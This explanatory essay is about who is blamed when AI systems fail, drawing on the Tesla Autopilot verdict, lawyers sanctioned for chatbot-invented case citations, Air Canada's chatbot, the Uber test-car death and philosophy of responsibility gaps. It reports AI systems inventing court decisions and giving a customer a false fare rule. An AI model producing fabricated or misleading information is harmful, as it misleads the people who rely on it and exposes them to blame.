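A federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed its 33% share, or $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victims.

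Tesla therefore got a third of the fault but owed about three-quarters of all the money awarded. The percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while the punitive damages reflect how badly the jury thought Tesla had behaved. A slider from 0 to 100 like the one in the lending experiments would have measured only the first judgment.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it let McGee use it on a road it wasn't designed for, didn't make sure he was watching, and didn't brake for objects outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United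 States of America* (2026) adds that the proposed features have drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake when nothing is there and get hit from behind.

Tesla's evidence clearly shows that McGee was reckless, but not that he was the only cause. If he would have kept his eyes on the road in an ordinary car, Autopilot contributed too. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* argues that McGee thought he could be on his phone because he trusted Autopilot to prevent a crash, and that Tesla's marketing had given him this impression. It is hard to know whether he would have driven differently in another car.

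Crash records mattered here too, but they hurt the manufacturer. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having certain crash data, but an outside researcher recovered them. Tesla argues that evidence about its handling of the data unfairly prejudiced the jury. If so, part of the $200 million may be punishment for what Tesla did after the crash.

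Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, the states of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the total to about $170 million. Tesla's own fallback is to limit punitive damages to an amount equal to its share, which would cut the total to about $85 million.

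Other juries and investigators have put more of the fault on drivers. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot found that Tesla bore no blame, and the driver had been drinking. After a Tesla later hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. The Benavides verdict suggests that such a finding helps the manufacturer but doesn't always clear it of blame.

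### Lawyers, and an airline's chatbot

Courts have had much less trouble deciding who is at fault when a lawyer files a brief citing cases an AI made up. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 in 2023. The judge saw nothing wrong with using AI itself, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had made things worse by defending the invented cases after the other side couldn't find them.

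The penalties haven't stopped the problem. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 such cases worldwide by November 2025, with several new ones each day. Many involved people representing themselves, and courts did not always impose a penalty.

Courts have differed on whether to punish lawyers or their firms for errors in filings prepared with AI. In July 2025, an Alabama judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case, but did not sanction their firm. One had inserted citations from ChatGPT, and the others had let the filings go out under their names without checking them. Two months earlier, a court-appointed official in California had ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalize the individual lawyers. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to prepare an outline, lawyers at the other had built a brief on it without checking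 the citations, and neither firm had caught the errors.

These lawyers' situation is about as close to Robin's as real cases get. They used an AI, skipped an easy check and were still blamed. But using the AI may have reduced their blame in one respect. A lawyer who made up six court decisions without AI would be committing deliberate fraud and could expect to lose the right to practice. Copying made-up decisions from a chatbot usually looks careless rather than fraudulent, and courts have mostly treated it as carelessness.

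A company can also be liable for what its AI tells the public. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the first argument, saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada could supervise the chatbot and Moffatt couldn't.

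### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that human operators sometimes become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame when an automated system fails even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator's reputation suffers, while people go on trusting the technology and the company behind it.

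One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall alarm then stopped, because the plane had become so slow that the computer treated the speed readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the alarm started again. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

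The pilots made serious mistakes. But pilots who rely on automation get less practice flying by hand, and then have to take over when flying is hardest. Elish complains that much of the public discussion focused on bad pilots more than on how the design of the plane and of the job had made those mistakes more likely.

For a case to fit the idea, it isn't enough that a person took the blame. The person must also have had little control. Most of the cases above fail one test or the other:

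| Case | Who bore the consequences | What the person could have done | Moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides | Driver found 67% at fault, Tesla owed $243 million | Watched the road | No |
| Invented citations | Lawyers, sometimes their firms | Looked up each case | No |
| Air Canada | The airline | Very little | No |
| Uber test car (2018) | Test operator convicted, Uber not charged | Watched the road | Partly |

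A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but its software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

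Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more control than the definition allows. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours in case it failed, which people are known to do badly. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention in its finding of probable cause and also criticized Uber's safety practices. The Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones rather than to assign liability, so it is free to list everyone who could have done better.

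The radiology experiments suggest how a moral crumple zone could form in an office. Participants sided against the radiologist about half the time even when the AI had missed the same bleed, so little or none of the blame shifted to the AI. Radiologists who read each scan themselves have enough control to deserve some of the blame. If a hospital made them approve twice as many scans because an AI had read them first, they would have less control, and jurors might not notice.

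### Cases that never reach a court

Verdict counts are not good evidence of whether courts usually blame firms or people, because most failures never lead to a lawsuit and most lawsuits settle. Databases of court decisions also leave out workers whose bosses quietly reprimand or fire them over an AI error, which may well be the most common kind of moral crumple zone.

Victims also tend to sue whoever can pay, so a collection of verdicts could greatly overstate how often firms are at fault. As an invented example, suppose that operators are mainly at fault in 70 of 100 failures and firms in 30, and that victims sue over 2% of the operators' failures and 20% of the firms'. Firms would then be mainly at fault in about 80% of the court cases, but only 30% of the failures. Criminal cases probably overstate the operators' share instead, since it is usually easier to prove that one person was reckless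 than that a company was.

Legal rules also change the outcomes of cases that do reach a jury. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and Benavides was unusual because the victim was a bystander. In most states, a driver who is 67% at fault can't recover anything. So if McGee had died instead and his family had sued, the same division of fault that cost Tesla $243 million would have cost it nothing. Lawyers are therefore likely to turn down many such families before anyone files a claim.

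The collection of invented citations is also biased, because it covers a kind of error that is easy to catch. Judges and opposing lawyers routinely look up citations, but a client may never find out that an AI gave their lawyer bad advice about whether to settle.

### What the law asks of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight. Companies that make "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, must design it so that a person can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Companies that use such AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties fall on the companies, not on the employee who oversees the AI. They address part of Elish's problem, because an overseer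 with training and authority has some control. But the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision, and an overseer who has ten seconds for each one has little control.

These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

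A separate EU directive on defective products covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, such as crash data, the court presumes that the product was defective.

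In the United States, the law mostly relies on duties that predate AI. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, so the lawyers whose filings cited invented cases had little to argue. Doctors must act as a reasonable physician would, and juries are still working out what that means when a doctor's judgment differs from an AI's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports Sokol's advice that doctors should write down their reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation. If the case goes to court, the jury would then have the doctor's reasoning from the time as well as the AI's flag.

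## Whether the evidence shows a responsibility gap

Courts and investigators in these cases nearly always found a person or a company to hold responsible. Some philosophers think this will get harder as AI does more on its own. They worry about responsibility gaps, in which an AI system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Such a gap could go unnoticed, because people who want someone to blame can usually find someone, even when blaming them is unfair.

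### The original argument

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing center, described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Put together, the two arguments go roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee what it would do.
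2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behavior, even in principle.
3. So neither of them is responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Sparrow adds step 4 by asking whom to put on trial if a robot weapon commits a war crime. The designers built it to make its own choices, so blaming them is a bit like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent it into battle but couldn't control whom it attacked. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks it is wrong to fight with weapons that leave nobody to answer for the killing.

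Step 3 doesn't clearly follow from step 2. Dog owners can't predict which visitor their dog will bite, but they know that dogs bite, so they are responsible for keeping hold of the leash. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions a proposal from a group at Harvard to sort AI agents much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever holds the leash. The comparison works for kinds of harm that people already expect from AI. It works less well for kinds that nobody had reason to expect, so the argument still stands for those cases.

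The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks because, as AIhub points out, "autonomy" has two meanings. Engineers use it for a machine that works without moment-to-moment direction. Kant used it for the ability of rational beings to give themselves moral laws, which he thought made them responsible for what they do. Adult children have autonomy in Kant's sense, so they take over responsibility from their parents. If a robot has only the engineers' kind, it can't take over responsibility from its designers, who are then more like the parents of a toddler. A stronger case for step 4 therefore makes it harder to excuse the designers.

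### Gaps in punishment and achievement

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that when a machine causes serious harm, people will want somebody to suffer for it, but often nobody will deserve to. He thinks this retribution gap is much harder to fill than a gap in liability. That seems right, because a legislature can make a manufacturer pay for harm that was nobody's fault, but it can't make an innocent person deserve punishment. Danaher worries that people will punish scapegoats, or lose respect for a legal system that refuses to punish them.

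In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues tested whether people have this desire in two studies with 3,559 people, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Participants wanted to punish automated agents, even though they didn't believe that doing so would deter anyone or achieve retribution. This supports Danaher's claim about what people want, but the studies can't show whether anyone deserves the punishment.

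Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, similarly argue that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI can produce good results that no worker can claim as an achievement. The experiments on credit measured something close to this. Robin lost some credit for using an LLM, but not all of it, and participants in the AI art competition still named the user as an author.

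Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* distinguishes the weak claim that some achievement gaps may appear from the strong claim that automation may leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. The experiments don't support the strong claim, because they don't measure what workers do with the time they save. A mathematician who no longer has to prove lemmas, for example, may lose one source of pride and find another in choosing which problems to pose.

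An achievement gap can exist without a responsibility gap. If Porsdam Mann and colleagues are right about the credit–blame asymmetry, a careless user can't claim an AI's success as an achievement but fully deserves the blame for its failure. A responsibility gap can arise only if none of the user, the developer and the employer was careless.

### Why there may be no gap

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can cope with new technology. Even when nobody seems to be at fault, people can demand an explanation from the company, make it fix the system, or stop using it. These responses are useful, but they don't always settle whether anyone deserves blame, because withdrawing a faulty product is often sensible even if everyone who made it was careful.

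Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that too many people are responsible for AI harms, rather than too few as is usually feared, and that the difficulty is working out what to do about all of them. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) similarly argues that the problem is either the old one of "many hands", in which many people each contribute a little, or the question of whether a group such as a company can itself be responsible.

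The court cases did involve several contributors. Both the test operator and Uber, for instance, contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death. But an outcome can have many contributors without anyone being to blame. If ten people worked on an AI and all took reasonable care, adding an eleventh careful person doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

Kiener can answer that responsibility covers more than blame. A later book, Kiener (2025), discusses a "Lorry Driver Paradox" and defends "strict moral answerability". In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be strange if he shrugged and drove on as though he had merely seen the accident. He owes the family some kind of response. A company whose carefully tested AI hurts someone is in a similar position. This seems right, and it means there can be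 many people who must answer for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who worry about gaps haven't explained clearly when they occur, and that the main reasons for fearing them are weak. When lightning burns down a barn, for example, nobody deserves blame, and the owner's insurance pays for a new one. But companies choose to use AI, and if handing it awkward decisions lets them avoid blame, they have a reason to create more gaps. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues, published after Königs wrote, make this a real concern, since people asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a vague goal.

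People may be able to fill a responsibility gap by volunteering. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* defends a more modest version, in which people who take responsibility make themselves answerable rather than liable to blame and punishment. The modest version is more convincing, because a general can promise to explain, apologize and resign, but can't become guilty of what a robot did by making a promise.

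Gong (2025) would assign responsibility to anyone who voluntarily did something that left the situation out of control and expected to benefit from doing it. Gong argues that every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person. This rule would usually assign responsibility to the executive who removed a safeguard to save money, not to the employee who was told to use the result. But it would also assign responsibility to a hospital that installed a well-tested AI and expected to benefit from it. Making that hospital pay for a rare error may be fair, but it doesn't follow that the hospital did anything wrong.

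A different approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person who designs or uses it has to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Giving someone a button to approve the system's decisions doesn't meet either condition by itself.

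### What experiments on blame can settle

Experiments on blame show whom people blame, not who deserves it. Their participants can go wrong in two ways that matter here.

People can blame someone who had no real control. This hides a responsibility gap without closing it, because people stop looking once they have a culprit. Henry, for example, got a good deal of blame even when he had only chatted to the AI about his plans, though he may have deserved almost none. The moral crumple zone is the same mistake made in an organization.

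People can also blame the AI, but they can't hold it accountable in any meaningful way, since it can't lose its job or pay damages. When Henry ordered the hacking, he and the AI together received about 134 points of blame, compared with about 123 when the AI chose the crime. Total blame therefore fell only slightly as the AI became more autonomous, but the blame on Henry, the only one a court could punish, fell by over 40%.

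Carro and Lagnado found that people did not blame the AI less when they could also rate the company that made it. People therefore seem to mean the AI itself, rather than loosely blaming the company, as they do when they say that a car is badly built. Some of that blame may never turn into pressure on anyone who could fix the problem.

The way researchers ask about blame can also hide a gap. Nyilasy and colleagues discuss both the responsibility gap and Kiener's idea of an abundance of responsible people, and note that either could give people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Their participants assigned more responsibility to the human, but the shared slider did not let them answer that nobody was responsible. A better experiment would let participants say that the harm was bad luck, then ask separately who should explain it, who should pay and whether anyone should be punished.

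Attribution studies can test claims about people, such as Danaher's claim that they want someone to suffer. The studies also matter to anyone who agrees with Tigard that responsibility depends on shared practices, because they show what some of those practices are. But these practices can be unfair. If most people would blame an employee for an error she couldn't have seen, that doesn't show she deserves the blame, and it is a reason to protect her.

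### One payment at three levels of delegation

Suppose Leila pays a building firm's suppliers with help from an AI agent. A fraudster posing as a timber supplier sends an email saying that the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent updates the account number and sends the fraudster £40,000. This scam is common, and the standard precaution is to call the supplier on a number the firm already has.

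**Leila approves each step.** The agent shows her the email and asks whether to change the account. She clicks yes without calling. She has control, and anyone in her job should know about this scam, so she deserves a good deal of blame. But if the firm gives her an hour a day to approve 400 steps, she has nine seconds for each, and much of the blame belongs to whoever set that workload.

**Leila approves only the result.** She sees a list of suppliers and amounts at the end of the day. They all match real invoices, and the list doesn't show that an account number has changed. She can stop any payment but has no reason to stop this one. The people most at fault are those who let the agent change account numbers and left the changes off her screen. She shares the blame only if she knew about this arrangement and said nothing.

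**Leila sees nothing until the supplier asks for its money.** She had no control over this payment, so the blame falls on whoever let the agent change account numbers without a phone call. That is Leila if she set it up that way, or her boss if the boss did it to save on staff, and Gong's rule gives the same answer.

The experiments suggest that observers would judge these cases rather differently:

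| What Leila sees | Who probably deserves the most blame | Whom observers would probably blame most |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Leila, if she had time to check | Leila |
| Only the result | Whoever designed or set up the approval process | Leila |
| Nothing until the harm | Whoever removed the phone call | The AI |

Nobody has tested these predictions. The second row is the most worrying, because Leila's approval makes it look as if she had control. An experiment could easily give people all three versions and vary whether the screen showed the new account number. If people blamed her equally either way, they would be basing their blame on her approval rather than on what she could have known.

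None of the three versions contains a responsibility gap, because somebody should have foreseen this fraud. A gap would arise if the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, the firm had limited it sensibly and Leila had checked everything she reasonably could, but the agent still sent the money to the wrong company because of a quirk that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody would deserve blame, but the firm would still owe the timber supplier £40,000.

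Genuine gaps of this kind are possible but probably uncommon. Most of the AI failures in the court cases involved a skipped check, a missing safeguard or a misleading design. But nobody has counted how often AI fails even though everyone involved was careful, and verdicts are a poor guide because few failures reach court.

Longer workflows make it harder to tell who is responsible. A paper published in *Digital Society* in 2026 calls one version of this problem a "responsibility cascade". In SmarterArticles' summary, a little more moral responsibility is lost with each step an agent's work passes through. In Leila's firm, one model might read the email, another might update the records and a third program might send the money, each from a different supplier. If a process has five steps and each works 98% of the time, the whole process fails almost 10% of the time, although each supplier can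 truthfully say that its own part is 98% reliable.

Whoever connected the five steps could have multiplied the numbers or tested the whole process. The cascade is therefore probably better as a description of how people in an organization lose track of responsibility than as proof that nobody has any.

### Giving every agent a human owner

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore summed up the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the claim.

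The vote shows what a selected group of experts believes, not what happens in companies. The panel article's recommendations are more useful, but two of them are in tension. One is to name a person accountable for every decision, and the other is to govern the whole system, including the developers and the company that uses it. As SmarterArticles points out, a company can name a person much more easily than it can govern a system.

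Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to help make decisions. In some jobs, the AI made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark." Workers also wanted a way to report exceptions the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry" because these workers answer for decisions they don't control.

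The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose contrasting cases and didn't speak to managers. But in a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić also found that workers had to defend AI decisions they hadn't made. The problem therefore isn't limited to a few loan officers.

Naming an owner can still help because, as the simple model of checking showed, it gives somebody more reason to look for errors. But it can't give that person enough time to check every decision. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a week and the owner can check 100 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the owner will find about one of the 20 errors. Blaming the owner for missing a particular error would be unfair, since they had only a 5% chance of seeing it. It would be fairer to ask whether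 they checked the 100 decisions and acted on any errors they found.

An owner also needs the power to stop the agent and the freedom to refuse the job. Champagne and Tonkens imagined somebody of high standing accepting responsibility for robots. A junior employee whose name a manager put on a form has accepted little responsibility.

### Making developers and employers share the cost

If Kiener is right that many people are usually responsible, the law should be able to hold more than one of them liable. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The person nearest to the harm may then have to answer for a developer's design choices.

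Shared liability could also correct some of the public's mistakes about blame. People blamed Henry less when Carro and Lagnado gave them a developer to consider. Leila might therefore get a fairer hearing if the developer were in court with her, at least if the developer had been careless.

But dividing the losses can leave nobody with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose it would cost £6,000 to add a warning about changed bank accounts, and the warning would prevent £12,000 in expected losses. If the developer, the building firm and its bank would each bear a third of the losses, each would save only £4,000 from the warning, so none of them would pay for it alone. They could agree to split the cost of the warning, but if they can't, it would be better to put most of the liability on whoever can add it most cheaply, which is probably the developer.

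Liability without fault also solves only part of the problem. It compensates victims without a long argument about who was careless, which is a big improvement for them. But it doesn't satisfy anyone who wants to see a guilty person punished, so Danaher's retribution gap would remain.

### Recording who decided what

People can't assign blame fairly if they don't know what happened. Srinivasan (2026) notes that usually nobody logs exchanges between AI agents, and that these exchanges are difficult to reconstruct afterward. She argues for building traceability into the systems from the start. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on part of this. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, treats agent identity and authentication as a research priority.

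The experiments on blame are a good argument for keeping records of what the AI did. The lending and car experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human when they can't tell who made a mistake, but mostly blame whoever made it when they can tell. A log could therefore protect a user who did nothing wrong. In Leila's second case, it would show that the agent changed the account number and that her screen didn't show the change.

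A log can also omit relevant decisions. If it lists only the agent's actions and the user's approvals, it will show that Leila approved the payment but not that a manager decided what she could see. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025) offers a framework and a graphical notation for mapping who is responsible for what, and for distinguishing different meanings of "responsible". Filling in such a map in advance would force a firm to write down who chose the safeguards before a failure gave the people involved good reasons to remember it differently.

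Even a perfect record can only reveal a responsibility gap, if there is one, and not close it. If the record shows that everyone took reasonable care, it gives no grounds for blaming any of them. It may also expose careful people to blame in hindsight, as a stored AI warning does to the radiologist who dismissed it.

### Giving credit for careful checking

The other remedies mostly add blame or shift it. Employers could also reward people for checking AI work well, which would make up for some of the credit they lose by using AI. No experiment has directly tested whether this makes people check more carefully.

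The closest evidence is that the mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than toward one who read it only afterward. Visible care can evidently reduce blame. It is less likely to earn credit, because people give little praise for duties such as checking. Employers would probably have to reward it deliberately.

They would also have to decide what to reward. If Leila gets a bonus for every payment she approves, she will approve them faster. If she gets one only for finding errors, she will earn almost no bonuses when the agent makes few errors, however carefully she reads. Her employer could plant errors to measure how careful she is without waiting for a serious real one.

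This would strengthen the incentive to check more than it would narrow the achievement gap. Spotting a subtle error that an AI and two colleagues missed takes skill, and Leila could be proud of it. Reading 400 correct payment requests a day is useful and tiring, but she is unlikely to regard it as an achievement, even with a bonus.
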